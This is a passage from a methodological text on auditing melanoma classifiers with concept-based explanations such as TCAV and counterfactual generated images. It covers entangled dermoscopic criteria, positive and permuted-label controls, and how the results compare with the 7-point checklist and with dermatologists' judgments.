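Every row uses the same concept images and network, but the sign of the response to irregular vessels changes with the contrast. All three sensitivities are valid. The "no vessels" contrast measures the effect of replacing a lesion without vessels with one that has irregular vessels, and the "opposite kind" contrast measures the effect of irregularity alone. Kim and colleagues proposed examples of an opposing concept as an alternative to random pictures. An auditor who wants to know whether a classifier responds to irregularity should use the "opposite kind" contrast.

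### Criteria that occur together

Nicolson and colleagues use the word "entangled" for a CAV that represents another concept besides its own. Formally, the CAV $v_1$ of one concept is entangled with a second concept if

$$a^{+}\cdot v_1 > a^{-}\cdot v_1$$

for the activations $a^{+}$ of every image with the second concept and the activations $a^{-}$ of every image without it.

Few real CAVs meet a condition on every pair of images, but an auditor can measure how close they come. For a streaks CAV, the measure is the chance that a random lesion with an atypical network lies further along the vector than a random lesion without one. This is an AUC, so 0.5 means no entanglement and 1 means the condition holds for every pair. The auditor should compute it only on lesions without streaks, because otherwise the result will be high just from lesions with an atypical network often having streaks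 too.

A table of cosine similarities between CAVs gives a quicker overview. Nicolson and colleagues tested this approach on artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes and controlled how often two concepts occurred together. When colour and shape were independent, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the similarity was slightly positive. When red and triangle always occurred together, it was almost as high as the similarity between CAVs fitted repeatedly to the same concept.

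The concept test was misleading even in the intermediate case, where triangles were the only red shape but also came in other colours. The network trained on these pictures got a high TCAV score for "red" on the class "striped triangles", although colour does not define this class. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, so it is unlikely to have relied on red.

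Counts from Derm7pt show what to expect for dermoscopic criteria. Suppose a network represents irregular streaks, an atypical pigment network and all other signs of melanoma in three perpendicular directions of equal strength, so that it keeps them perfectly apart. Suppose too that an auditor fits a pattern for each criterion and for the diagnosis itself, and uses all the remaining images as the contrast set. From the frequencies that Nápoles and colleagues report, the vectors would have these cosine similarities, leaving chance aside:

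| | Irregular streaks | Atypical network | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular streaks | 1 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Atypical network | 0.76 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Melanoma | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1 |

This similarity between CAVs comes entirely from the concept images, so a high value doesn't show that the classifier confuses streaks with an atypical pigment network. To test for confusion, the auditor can refit the CAVs on matched images and check whether the similarity remains. Adding a CAV for the diagnosis to the table also helps, because it shows which criteria are acting as proxies for melanoma.

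A low similarity between two concepts' CAVs can also mislead, because random variation between fits pulls similarities towards zero. If repeated fits of each concept, with fresh images, have a similarity of only 0.3, then an observed similarity of 0.11 between the two concepts corresponds to about 0.11/0.3, or 0.37, without the noise. The tables of Nicolson and colleagues show the similarity between repeated fits, but those fits share their concept images, so the CAVs look more repeatable than they are.

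### Can an auditor separate correlated criteria?

The simplest remedy is to choose the images better. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that all the images used to fit an artifact's CAV usually need to come from one class. If the images with the artifact and those without it both represent that class well, the real signs of disease should not affect the boundary between them. This works well for a ruler but less well for irregular streaks, because the other dermoscopic criteria remain unbalanced between the two sets.

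The auditor can also correct the vectors after fitting them, by subtracting the streaks vector's component along the vector for an atypical pigment network. This makes the two vectors perpendicular. Wenkmann and Garreau cite a related method by Soni and colleagues, who use such a step to separate concept from non-concept examples.

When applied to two criteria, this correction can replace one error with another. In the Derm7pt example, ignoring other signs of melanoma, let the first entry of each vector stand for streaks and the second for an atypical network. The pattern for streaks is then (1, 0.41), the pattern for an atypical network is (0.43, 1), and the correct streaks direction is (1, 0). Subtracting the part of the streaks pattern that lies along the network pattern leaves (0.69, −0.30), which represents streaks without an atypical network. Its similarity to the correct direction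 is 0.92, compared with 0.93 before the correction. If the classifier responded only to an atypical network, the test would falsely indicate that streaks raise the melanoma logit before the correction and lower it afterward.

The correction fails because the vector for an atypical network itself contains streaks. Fitting all the criteria together avoids this. For each activation, the auditor runs a regression on the labels for all seven criteria and the diagnosis:

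$$a = a_0 + \sum_k c_k h_k + d\,h_{\text{mel}} + \text{error}$$

Here $c_k$ is 1 if the image shows criterion $k$, $d$ is 1 for a melanoma, and $h_k$ is the change in the activations that goes with criterion $k$ when the other labels stay the same. In the example, this gives (1, 0) for streaks. It also uses every image, whereas matching discards some. For streaks in Derm7pt, holding an atypical network and the diagnosis constant increases the variance of the direction by about 40%, which is much less than the increase from using 25 images instead of 237.

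The regression assumes that the effects add up, so that streaks change the activations in the same way in a melanoma and in a nevus. It can't adjust for unlabelled features, and labelling mistakes leave some of the correlation in place. If the network represents two criteria along the same direction, no choice of vectors will separate its responses to them. *Concept whitening*, a method by Chen and colleagues that Nicolson and colleagues cite, separates concepts during training, so it doesn't help an auditor who has a finished classifier.

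### A robustness procedure

An auditor can combine these checks by changing one choice at a time and recording whether the result survives.

1. **Set a baseline.** Before looking at any scores, the auditor fixes the criteria, layer, type of vector, target images and contrast set. The result for each criterion is the mean sensitivity along a CAV of length 1, minus the average for CAVs with shuffled labels. Its sign gives the direction of the response and its size gives the ranking. TCAV scores are less suitable for ranking because several criteria can tie at 1.
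2. **Redraw the images.** The auditor refits each CAV 200 times, using a random half of the concept set and a random half of the contrast set. For a pattern, the halves scatter around the full-set vector about as much as full-set vectors would scatter across new samples of the full size. The spread therefore needs no further correction.
3. **Change the source.** The auditor repeats the test with images from another collection, with equal numbers of images and the same kind of contrast.
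4. **Change the contrast.** Where the labels allow it, the auditor compares the criterion with its absence, with its regular form and with random lesions.
5. **Match on diagnosis.** The auditor gives both sets the same mix of diagnoses, and then adjusts for the other criteria with the joint regression.

For each of the last four steps, the report should give the share of fits in which each criterion keeps its baseline sign, and the average rank correlation with the baseline. Pooling the steps would hide failures, because 200 stable redraws would outweigh one reversal after matching. Rank correlations across only seven criteria are also easy to overinterpret, since two unrelated rankings reach a correlation of 0.7 about one time in twenty.

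A sign reversal means something different at each step. If the sign changes in many of the redraws, the auditor has too few images or the response is close to zero. If the sign holds in 98% of the redraws but reverses after matching, the original sign was probably due to the diagnosis or another criterion. A reversal between contrast sets may be a real property of the classifier, as in the vessels example, and the auditor should then report each result with the contrast set used.

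Some criteria can't go through every step. PH2 does not distinguish regular from irregular streaks, so it cannot serve as a second source of images for irregular streaks. It also has no lesions without a pigment network, so it cannot provide "absent" images to contrast with an atypical network. The auditor should list such steps as untested rather than count them as passed.

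## Checking the test on classifiers whose cue is known

A result can stay the same across every set of concept images and still be wrong, because each repetition uses the same kind of test and nobody knows which cues the classifier really uses. An auditor can check the test itself only on a classifier whose cues are known.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, tested TCAV on pictures of coloured bars. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and made 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical ones green. With enough training images, the network learned to ignore colour, and its predictions stayed the same when the researchers recoloured a bar. TCAV still gave colour the maximum score of 1.0. When they balanced the colours within each class, TCAV correctly gave colour no importance.

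Another check is to retrain the network on shuffled labels, which removes the relationship it was supposed to learn. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They argue that if an explanation stays the same after a network is retrained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot have explained how the scans relate to the diagnosis. Some heat-map methods did badly. One still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits when the network had been trained on random labels.

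*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "significant" activity. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes that error. Neural networks also show effects that are well above chance but no larger than in a network with random weights, and the correction does not remove those.

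Planted artifacts such as a lens circle also provide a known answer, but a test that detects a dark circle may still miss a pigment network. In November 2026, Rahman and colleagues published what they believe is the first study to test concept explanations on classifiers trained to detect dermoscopic criteria. They trained about 70 classifiers in all and compared TCAV with two other methods.

### Changing one criterion in a generated image

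One of those methods estimates the quantity that Goyal and colleagues call the causal concept effect:

$$\text{CaCE} = E\left[f(I)\mid do(C=1)\right] - E\left[f(I)\mid do(C=0)\right]$$

Here $f(I)$ is the classifier's output for an image $I$, and $do(C=1)$ means making the concept $C$ present and leaving everything else unchanged. A program can easily redraw a bar in another colour. To make such changes in skin lesions, Rahman and colleagues trained a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image, on ISIC 2020 images and their pseudo-labels for the seven checklist criteria. They generate one image with one label set to 0 and another with that label set to 1, keep the noise and the other six labels the same, and record the change in the classifier's logit.

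They repeated this from four starting points. Two used the pseudo-labels of real benign lesions and real melanomas, and the other two used an artificial "typical" lesion of each kind.

Turning a knob also changes criteria other than its own. Goyal and colleagues had warned that a generator asked for a bicycle may also add a car if the two often occur together in its training images. Similarly, the pigmentation knob also added a veil, and the vascular knob lowered the score for pigment network by 1.1 standard deviations. The knobs for pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation and regression structures each raised their own criterion more than any other knob did, but those for veil, streaks, and dots and globules did not.

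### Why the first controls failed

The first two positive controls were classifiers for pigmentation and for a blue-whitish veil. Rahman and colleagues trained each one to distinguish the quarter of training images with the highest pseudo-labels for its criterion from the quarter with the lowest. They trained a third classifier on shuffled melanoma labels.

Before the first run, they wrote a rule into the code. From at least three of the four starting points, each positive control had to respond most strongly to its own knob, and that response had to be positive and significant. The largest response of the permuted-label classifier had to stay below a quarter of the median for the melanoma classifiers.

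The veil control failed from all four starting points. Its two groups of training images differed far more in vascular structures and pigment network than in veil, and the classifier apparently learned those differences. The vascular and pigmentation knobs each raised its logit by 4.9, but the veil knob raised it by only 1.2.

TCAV passed this control in 6 of 8 settings. However, its concept set consisted of images with high veil pseudo-labels, and the same pseudo-labels had defined the control's training groups, so both had the same confound. The vector and the classifier could both be tracking vessels and missing networks instead of the veil, and the result would still be labeled "veil".

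The failure probably had another cause besides the confounded control. Other knobs raised the veil score more than the veil knob did, so even a perfect veil detector might have responded more strongly to one of them. A positive control can fail because the control is bad, the method is bad or both, so the auditor has to examine the control's training images before concluding that the method is at fault.

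### Pairs that differ in one criterion

For the second attempt, Rahman and colleagues built matched positive controls. These learned from the one-to-one pairs of high-label and low-label images with the same diagnosis. To match the other six criteria, the researchers measured the distance between images $i$ and $j$ as

$$d_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_{k\neq t}\left(s_{ik}-s_{jk}\right)^2}$$

where $t$ is the target criterion and $s_{ik}$ is image $i$'s label for criterion $k$, in standard deviations. They kept a pair if the distance was at most 0.5, or 1.0 for regression structures. Two images that differ by 0.3 in veil, by 0.4 in streaks and in no other non-target criterion would just qualify.

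Some researchers treat a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups as meaningful, although there is no consensus (Austin, 2009, *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*). The matched pairs exceeded this threshold in at least one criterion other than the target, but their largest imbalance was at most about 7% of the intended difference. For the failed veil control, the largest imbalance was almost four times the intended difference.

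The researchers built four controls for each of the four criteria with reasonably specific knobs: three ResNet-50 networks with different random starting values and one vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and processes them together. On held-out pairs, the controls detected their own label with an AUC of 0.909 to 0.998. Limiting the controls to these four criteria favours the counterfactual method, because TCAV does not need knobs and the researchers could have tested it on all seven.

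### How many targets each method found

The third method was a linear regression on concept scores, unrelated to the regression structures in the checklist. Rahman and colleagues used their second label model to score 969 real test images for the seven criteria, then fitted a linear model to predict each classifier's logit from those scores and the image's average colour. The method counts as finding the target if the target criterion has the largest coefficient.

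For TCAV, the target had to have the highest mean score of the seven criteria, and differ significantly from random CAVs, in at least 6 of 8 settings. The settings combined two layers, two ways of choosing concept images and two groups of target images.

| Method | Matched controls found | Agreement between seeds | Response to permuted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual images | 16 of 16 | 0.883 | 0.47 |
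| Regression on concept scores | 16 of 16 | 0.976 | 0.45 |
| TCAV, researchers' version | 11 of 16 | 0.318 | 0.83 |
| TCAV, Captum defaults | 0 of 3 | 0.209 | 0.89 |

The third column gives the mean rank correlation between results for classifiers with the same architecture but different random starting values. The last column gives the largest response of one permuted-label classifier divided by the median for the melanoma classifiers. Responses are first adjusted for the spread of each classifier's logits, which is unnecessary for TCAV scores.

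TCAV found the target in 11 of the 16 controls, far more than the two or so expected from picking one of the seven criteria at random for each control. The failures were concentrated in the vision transformers. TCAV missed the target in all four of them, but in only one of the 12 ResNet-50 controls, which was a pigmentation control.

Rahman and colleagues attribute part of TCAV's weak recovery to the last layers of ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, where only a linear step follows and every score is 0 or 1. This cannot explain the pattern of failures, because almost all the ResNet-50 controls passed. A more likely cause is the way they averaged activations. A standard vision transformer of this kind has 197 internal positions, but its output step uses only the one that collects information for the diagnosis. At the last block, a CAV fitted to the average of all positions mostly describes the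 other 196, which no longer affect the logit. Half of the eight settings used the last block, so a fault there could by itself make a control fail. Nobody has tested this explanation, but an auditor can do so by fitting the CAV to the position that the output step uses.

At the last ResNet-50 layer, several criteria can tie at a mean TCAV score of 1. The researchers broke ties by the angle between the CAV and the gradient, so some of the passes at this layer may be due more to the angle than to the TCAV score.

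Captum's default version did worse, but on a much smaller test. Rahman and colleagues ran it on three matched controls and only at the last of their two layers, where nearly all its scores were exactly 0 or 1. It provides no angle for breaking ties, so they broke them by the order in which the criteria were listed. The result is a good reason to avoid the default settings at the last layer, but it is little evidence of how Captum would do at an earlier one.

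The four controls for each criterion used the same image pairs, so the 16 controls are not 16 independent tests. The researchers counted a criterion as recovered if a method passed at least three of its four controls. TCAV recovered three criteria and missed pigmentation, where it passed two controls. The counterfactual method recovered all four criteria. The methods differed by one criterion, so the evidence for ranking one above the other is weaker than it appears from the control counts, 11 against 16.

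### Did the methods share labels with the controls?

The counterfactual method had an advantage similar to the one that helped TCAV pass the veil control. The same model had produced the pseudo-labels for both the generator's knobs and the matched controls, so a knob and a control could both reflect that model's mistakes. Rahman and colleagues therefore built new pairs with labels from their second model. There were too few of these pairs to test regression structures, but for the other three criteria the counterfactual method found the target in all 12 controls.

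This makes a shared labelling error less likely but doesn't rule it out, because both models were trained on the same Derm7pt images. The regression method also found all 12 targets, but that test was circular because the method predicts the logit from the scores that defined the controls' labels. The researchers did not run TCAV on these controls.

Matched controls are an easy test for the regression method, even without shared labels. The method's main weakness is that it can attribute the effect of one criterion to another when the two occur together, and matching removes most of that correlation. Melanoma classifiers learn from images in which the criteria do occur together, so a perfect score on matched controls and an agreement of 0.976 between seeds do not show that the method describes a melanoma classifier correctly.

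### What 18 permuted-label classifiers revealed

The permuted-label classifier separated the methods less clearly than it first seemed. With the counterfactual method, its largest response to a knob was 2.3% of the median for the melanoma classifiers, compared with 83% for TCAV. But its logits hardly varied between images, so a knob could not change them by much. Their standard deviation was 0.12, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers. Dividing each response by the standard deviation of the classifier's logits raised the counterfactual method's figure from 2.3% to 47%.

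The low spread probably comes from the training procedure. Rahman and colleagues also shuffled the validation labels and stopped training when validation performance no longer improved, so the network may have learned very little. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues trained their networks until they fitted more than 95% of the shuffled training labels. An auditor who uses shuffled labels should say which training procedure produced the classifier, because a network that has memorised thousands of labels may respond differently from one that has barely changed.

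Rahman and colleagues then trained 17 more permuted-label classifiers with new shuffles. Only 11 of the 18 would have met the original condition on the size of the response, so the result from a single classifier depends partly on chance.

The significance test for the counterfactual method found a positive response in 13% of the combinations of classifier, knob and starting point. If these classifiers had ignored the knobs, a two-sided test at the 5% level should have found a positive response in at most 2.5%. The extra positives may be real responses by the individual classifiers, because a network pretrained on everyday photographs may well respond to a darker lesion, whatever labels it is later trained on. The researchers can establish that one classifier responds by testing it on many generated images, but they have to compare classifiers to establish that it learned the response from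 melanomas.

The same reasoning applies to TCAV's t-test. Fitting 500 CAVs repeats the measurement on a single trained network, and a very small p-value can reflect a response the network would have had even if it had been trained without correct diagnoses.

Rankings were no safer. Eleven of the 18 permuted-label classifiers responded most to the pigmentation knob, and the rule for matched controls would have accepted four of them as pigmentation detectors and one as a pigment network detector. That is more than a quarter of the classifiers that had nothing to detect. After seeing this, the researchers calculated a standardised margin for each target $t$:

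$$M_t = \frac{\Delta_t - \max_{k\neq t}\Delta_k}{\sigma_z}$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the average change in the logit when knob $k$ goes from 0 to 1, and $\sigma_z$ is the standard deviation of the classifier's logits on real images. The margins for all eight pigment network controls, all eight vascular controls and seven of eight pigmentation controls were larger than for any permuted-label classifier. The margins for regression structures were between −0.06 and +0.04, so those four controls had barely passed the ranking rule.

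This comparison did not include TCAV, so nobody knows how many of the 18 classifiers would have passed TCAV's rule of 6 settings out of 8.

### What the counterfactual method found in melanoma classifiers

Turning the pigmentation knob from 0 to 1 raised the melanoma logit in all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC 2020, by 3.12 on average. A rise of that size would take a lesion's predicted probability of melanoma from 10% to about 72%. However, this is an extreme change in pigmentation, since three quarters of the training images had a pigmentation label below 0.232.

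Rahman and colleagues compared the first six of these classifiers with the permuted-label classifiers and with six others trained on HAM10000:

| Knob | ISIC 2020, logits | ISIC 2020, standardised | Permuted labels, 95th percentile | HAM10000, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigmentation | +2.77 | 1.01 | 0.88 | +4.01 |
| Regression structures | +2.17 | 0.78 | 0.43 | +0.53 |
| Vascular structures | +0.29 | 0.11 | 0.05 | −1.08 |

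The pigment network knob had almost no effect in the first six classifiers. Its effect averaged +0.05 and did not exceed the 95th percentile for permuted labels.

The finding for pigmentation is the best supported because it held after retraining and on a second training collection. The melanoma classifiers' average response to pigmentation was about four times the average for permuted-label classifiers, but at least one permuted-label classifier must have had a response of 0.88 or more, close to the melanoma classifiers' average. The finding for regression structures is much weaker because its controls had margins near zero and the effect mostly disappeared in the HAM10000 classifiers.

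Because the pigmentation knob also adds a veil, the researchers estimated how much each measured change in the images contributed to the effect. The veil accounted for only 3% to 18%, while pigmentation and overall colour each accounted for more. In the 31 image series where pigmentation changed more than any other criterion, the logit still rose by about 2. But the measured changes explained only 10% to 29% of the variation in the logits, which may therefore also depend on something that neither the criteria nor the average colour captures.

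An independent approach gives similar evidence. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues trained generators to alter images until a classifier's output changed, then asked two dermatologists how the images differed. For all five classifiers, the most frequent difference was darker pigmentation.

Although both methods had found all 16 control targets, the regression on concept scores gave different results from the generator for the first six classifiers, which are the ones of interest. Vascular structures had the largest coefficient in all six, and the coefficient for regression structures was negative. The generator's side effects may explain the disagreement about vessels. In the images from the vascular knob, the vascular change raised the logit by 0.40 to 1.25, while decreases in other criteria lowered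 it by 0.12 to 0.77. The opposite signs for regression structures remain unexplained.

### Limits of the comparison

The generated images measure only 128 by 128 pixels, which may be too coarse to show the fine lines of a pigment network. The classifiers also separated melanomas from benign lesions with an AUC of only 0.629 to 0.677 on generated images, compared with 0.870 to 0.913 on real images. They may therefore respond differently to generated lesions than to patients' lesions.

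Pseudo-labels also limit the result for pigment network. The label is meant to rise from 0 for no network to 0.5 for a typical one and 1 for an atypical one. The second label model could barely distinguish typical from atypical networks in PH2, and no dermatologist checked the generated images. If the knob mostly adds a typical network, which suggests a nevus, an effect near zero is weak evidence about whether the classifiers use an atypical one.

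The verdict on TCAV applies only to the versions that Rahman and colleagues ran. Their own version used weight vectors, averaged activations and concept sets not matched on the other criteria. They did not test Pahde and colleagues' patterns or Schnoor and colleagues' graded scores. Either of these, or matched concept sets, might have done better.

The researchers wrote the rules for the matched controls after the first rule had failed but before they knew the new results. For later rules, they printed a digital fingerprint, a code that changes if anyone edits the text. The fingerprint identifies the rule but does not prove when they wrote it, and they did not register any rule with an outside body. They devised the standardised margin after seeing the data, so it needs a test on new controls.

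A matched control also depends on its criterion far more than a melanoma classifier is likely to, so a method that finds the cue in the control may still miss a weaker one. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a graded check on photographs of faces and everyday scenes, with a shortcut planted at eleven rates from 0% to 100%. The paper's own method tracked the model's growing reliance on the shortcut, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82. None of the three versions of a competing concept method did so reliably on both collections.

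### A control protocol

An auditor can apply the same design to TCAV or to any other concept test, with changes that address the problems above.

1. **Fix the test and the rule.** The auditor chooses the layer, type of vector, concept sets and pass mark, and deposits them with an outside registry before training any control.
2. **Build matched pairs.** The auditor matches images on the diagnosis and the other six criteria. A second set of labels, preferably from experts, then shows whether the pairs are balanced. With fewer than 50 training pairs, the criterion counts as untested.
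3. **Train the positive controls.** Each criterion needs several, with the same architecture and training recipe as the classifier under audit. The auditor confirms on held-out pairs that each control has learned its label. Some controls should learn from labels that follow the criterion only part of the time, to show how weak a cue the test can find.
4. **Train the permuted-label classifiers.** Nineteen are the minimum for a p-value of 0.05. A Bonferroni correction for seven criteria requires 139, so a smaller audit should report where the result falls among the permuted-label results and make no claim of significance.
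5. **Keep the labels apart.** The concept images should come from a different source than the labels that define the controls. Otherwise the test can pass by sharing their confounds, as TCAV did with the veil.
6. **Run the identical test on every classifier.** For TCAV, the mean change in the logit for a 1% step along the CAV can replace the knob's effect in the standardised margin.
7. **Decide criterion by criterion.** The test is usable for a criterion if most of its controls have a larger margin than every permuted-label classifier. If they do not, the auditor checks the balance of the pairs before rejecting the test.
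8. **Audit the melanoma classifier.** The auditor reports only the criteria that passed, and calculates a p-value for each response as for shuffled CAVs, with permuted-label classifiers in their place.

The auditor counts the permuted-label classifiers whose response is at least as high if the tested response raises the melanoma logit, or at least as low if it lowers it. If the direction was not fixed in advance, the auditor doubles the smaller of the two p-values. Where retraining is possible, the auditor can train several melanoma classifiers from different starting weights to check whether the response comes from the training data or is specific to one network.

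An outside auditor often cannot follow steps 3 and 4 exactly, because a manufacturer may not release its training images or training procedure. The closest substitute is to train controls with the same architecture on public images. These controls can reveal a fault such as the one with vision transformers, but they cannot show how the manufacturer's own network would have responded if it had been trained without correct diagnoses.

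## Comparing the result with dermatologists' expectations

An auditor should write down the expected results before running the test, because an auditor who looks at the scores first can find a medical reason for almost any of them. For example, when the signs of melanoma also raised the seborrheic keratosis score, Lucieri and colleagues found an earlier study of keratoses that could explain it. A low score would have been just as easy to explain, since a keratosis is benign.

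### The table of expected signs

| Criterion | Contrast set | Expected effect on the melanoma logit | Checklist points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | Typical network | Raises it | 2 |
| Blue-whitish veil | No veil | Raises it | 2 |
| Atypical vascular pattern | No atypical vessels | Raises it | 2 |
| Irregular streaks | Regular streaks | Raises it | 1 |
| Irregular dots and globules | Regular dots and globules | Raises it | 1 |
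| Irregular blotches | Regular blotches | Raises it | 1 |
| Regression structures | No regression | Raises it | 1 |
| Typical pigment network | No network | Lowers it | 0 |
| Regular streaks | No streaks | Lowers it | 0 |
| Regular dots and globules | No dots or globules | Lowers it | 0 |

The table includes the contrast set because the sign can depend on it. The last three expectations come from the wider dermoscopy literature. The checklist gives 0 points whether a structure is absent or regular, so a classifier unaffected by typical pigment networks would still be consistent with it.

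### Agreement in sign and agreement in ranking

Sign agreement is the share of criteria whose effect has the expected direction. Ranking agreement measures whether the criteria worth two points have larger effects than those worth one.

The TCAV score is a poor basis for a ranking because it ignores the size of the effect. The checklist awards points when a criterion is present, so the closest equivalent is the change in the logit when the criterion appears. An auditor can estimate this as

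$$E_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i^{\top}h_k$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the melanoma logit for target image $i$, $m$ is the number of target images, and $h_k$ is the pattern for criterion $k$. The pattern keeps its original length here, because scaling it to length 1 would discard how strongly the criterion changes the activations.

The checklist's odds ratios provide a rough scale for these effects. In a classifier with two diagnoses, the logit is the logarithm of the odds, so an odds ratio of 5, the cut-off for a major criterion, corresponds to a rise of about 1.6 in the logit. If a veil raises the logit by only 0.05, the direction of the effect matches the checklist, but the classifier hardly uses the veil.

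Because the checklist has only two weights, it predicts the order of effects only for the 12 pairs that combine one of the three major criteria with one of the four minor ones. Suppose the effects, from largest to smallest, are veil, irregular streaks, atypical network, atypical vessels, blotches, globules and regression. The major criterion then has the larger effect in 10 of the 12 pairs. This is weak evidence of agreement, because 11% of all possible orders would match the checklist at least as well if every order were equally likely. Only a match on all 12 pairs would have a probability below 5% (1 in 35).

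The checklist's weights may also be wrong for a given image collection. The Derm7pt percentages that Nápoles and colleagues report give an odds ratio of about 10 for irregular streaks and about 9 each for a veil and an atypical network. Irregular streaks would therefore be a major criterion in this collection under the 1998 rule. However, the 1998 study used atypical nevi as its comparison lesions, while Derm7pt also contains ordinary nevi and other benign lesions. A classifier that responds more to streaks than to a veil may simply have learned to do so from images like these.

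A mismatch in ranking is also weak evidence of a fault because TCAV rankings often change when the same classifier is retrained.

### Why matching signs are weaker evidence than they look

On Derm7pt, Lucieri and colleagues found the expected sign for all eight specific criteria (three benign and five suspicious). If each sign were an independent coin toss, the chance of eight matches would be 1 in 256. But the signs are not independent, because some have to match if others do.

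PH2 shows this most clearly. It has 84 images with a typical network and 116 with an atypical one, which together make up all 200 images. The contrast set for "typical" is therefore the concept set for "atypical". Both CAVs come from the same boundary and point in opposite directions, so if no sensitivity is exactly zero,

$$\text{TCAV}_{\text{atypical}} = 1 - \text{TCAV}_{\text{typical}}$$

Refitting on different random splits makes the two scores differ slightly, but it does not turn one result into two.

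Derm7pt has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it also contains lesions without each structure. Suppose the regular, irregular and absent groups are equally far apart in the layer's activations, and the contrast set for each criterion contains all the remaining images in proportion. The counts from Lucieri and colleagues then imply these cosine similarities between the CAVs of opposite forms:

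| Pair of CAVs | Images without the structure | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Regular and irregular dots and globules | 133 of 823 | −0.85 |
| Typical and atypical pigment network | 272 of 823 | −0.49 |
| Regular and irregular streaks | 490 of 823 | 0.04 |

The two results for dots and globules are close to being a single result, while those for streaks are nearly separate.

The auditor can also use these similarities to correct the figure of 1 in 256. If the classifier's gradient pointed in a random direction, the correlation between the sensitivities to two CAVs would equal the CAVs' cosine similarity. Suppose the auditor reverses the three benign CAVs, so that all eight should raise the melanoma logit. If every pair then has a similarity of 0.5, the chance that all eight signs match is 1 in 9. With a similarity of 0.8, it is about 1 in 4.

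Scores for nevus do not add eight more confirmations, because ordinary training tends to make them mirror the melanoma scores.

A more serious problem arises if the auditor has not matched the images on diagnosis. The CAVs for the suspicious criteria then all point partly towards melanoma, as does the gradient of an accurate classifier, so the expected signs can appear even if the classifier uses none of the criteria.

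An auditor could measure this effect with a network like the one that Defresne and colleagues trained on images with a box over the lesion. If the concept and target images have the same box, it hides any streaks or veils from the network. Any expected signs that still appear must come from the diagnosis or from something else outside the lesion.

### When the classifier is right and the checklist is not

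The checklist is a simplified rule that a doctor can apply from memory. It adds the points for each criterion regardless of which others are present, and this does not always fit the data. In Derm7pt, 73% of the 159 lesions with both a veil and irregular dots and globules are melanomas. The figures from Nápoles and colleagues imply that only about 5 of the other 36 lesions with a veil are melanomas. That is about 14%, below the 24.9% for the whole collection.

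The estimate is rough because it depends on 36 images and rounded percentages. Still, a classifier that counted a veil as suspicious only alongside irregular globules might suit these images better than a rule that always adds two points for a veil. Its average response to a veil would be smaller than expected from the checklist, but this would not be a fault.

Rahman and colleagues found that darker pigmentation had a large effect on melanoma classifiers, although irregular blotches count for only one point. They treat this as a question for clinical validation rather than a defect, partly because no expert had checked whether the generated images showed irregular forms.

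A classifier can also fit the checklist well and still rely on artifacts. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Paccotacya-Yanque, Bissoto and Avila (2024) compared seven explanation methods on one melanoma classifier. One method used Derm7pt labels to build a decision tree that reproduced the classifier's decisions with an AUC of 0.88. Another, which did not start from a list of criteria, found colour patches and hair among the most important concepts for benign lesions. The researchers warn that forcing a network's activations onto a given set of human concepts can hide such cues and make the network look better than it is.

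### What dermatologists have said about concept explanations

No published study appears to have asked dermatologists to rate TCAV results. Lucieri and colleagues had a dermatologist as a co-author but compared their TCAV scores with descriptions in the medical literature. The systematic review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers that used explainable AI for skin cancer diagnosis, only eight of which gave written explanations using concepts familiar to dermatologists.

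The closest thing to an expert review of a CAV-based system is *Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare* (Zicari et al., 2021). It assessed an early prototype of ExAID, which the German research centre DFKI developed. Thirty-five experts in medicine, law, ethics, computer science and other fields joined the developers in three online workshops. Groups of three to five then worked separately before combining their findings.

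Two dermatologists on the team wrote that explanations could help doctors accept such a system, because doctors are used to getting reasons with a second opinion. But they objected that dermoscopy has no uniformly accepted criteria. Many dermatologists learn it from weekend courses or books, or teach themselves. The two wanted recognised expert groups to agree on criteria first and then validate the tool, and they wanted someone to check whether the existing criteria can be transferred directly to AI. A single column of expected signs therefore hides disagreement among doctors, and an auditor would do better to have several dermatologists fill in the table separately.

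Specialists in evidence-based medicine at the workshops also raised the problem of overdiagnosis, the detection of melanomas that would never have harmed the patient. They cited an Australian estimate that 54% of melanomas in women and 58% in men were overdiagnosed in 2012. A classifier could use every criterion as dermatologists do and still add to this problem. The developers had not considered overdiagnosis before, and the discussions led them to redefine the system's aim. The assessment gathered expert opinions about a design, and the prototype had not been tested in a clinical trial.

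### Dermatologists naming the features themselves

DeGrave and colleagues audited five classifiers, including two smartphone apps. For each classifier, they trained one generator on dermoscopic images and another on ordinary photographs. From a starting image, the generator made two versions, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Without knowing which was which, two dermatologists chose the version that looked more like a melanoma and then recorded how the two versions differed. They had no list of expected effects to confirm. In all, they examined thousands of images.

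*Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (journal version published online in 2023) reports that the most common difference was darker pigmentation, usually in the malignant version of an image. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which were missing from its training data. On dermoscopic images, three of the five classifiers (DeepDerm, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection) also responded to an atypical pigment network, as the checklist would suggest.

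This design gives better evidence about whether a feature raises or lowers the classifier's output than about how features rank in importance. DeGrave and colleagues note that how often a feature appears in the records depends partly on how easily dermatologists notice it and on how many images it applies to. A feature that changes only faintly, and in few lesions, could therefore rank low even if it strongly affects the output.

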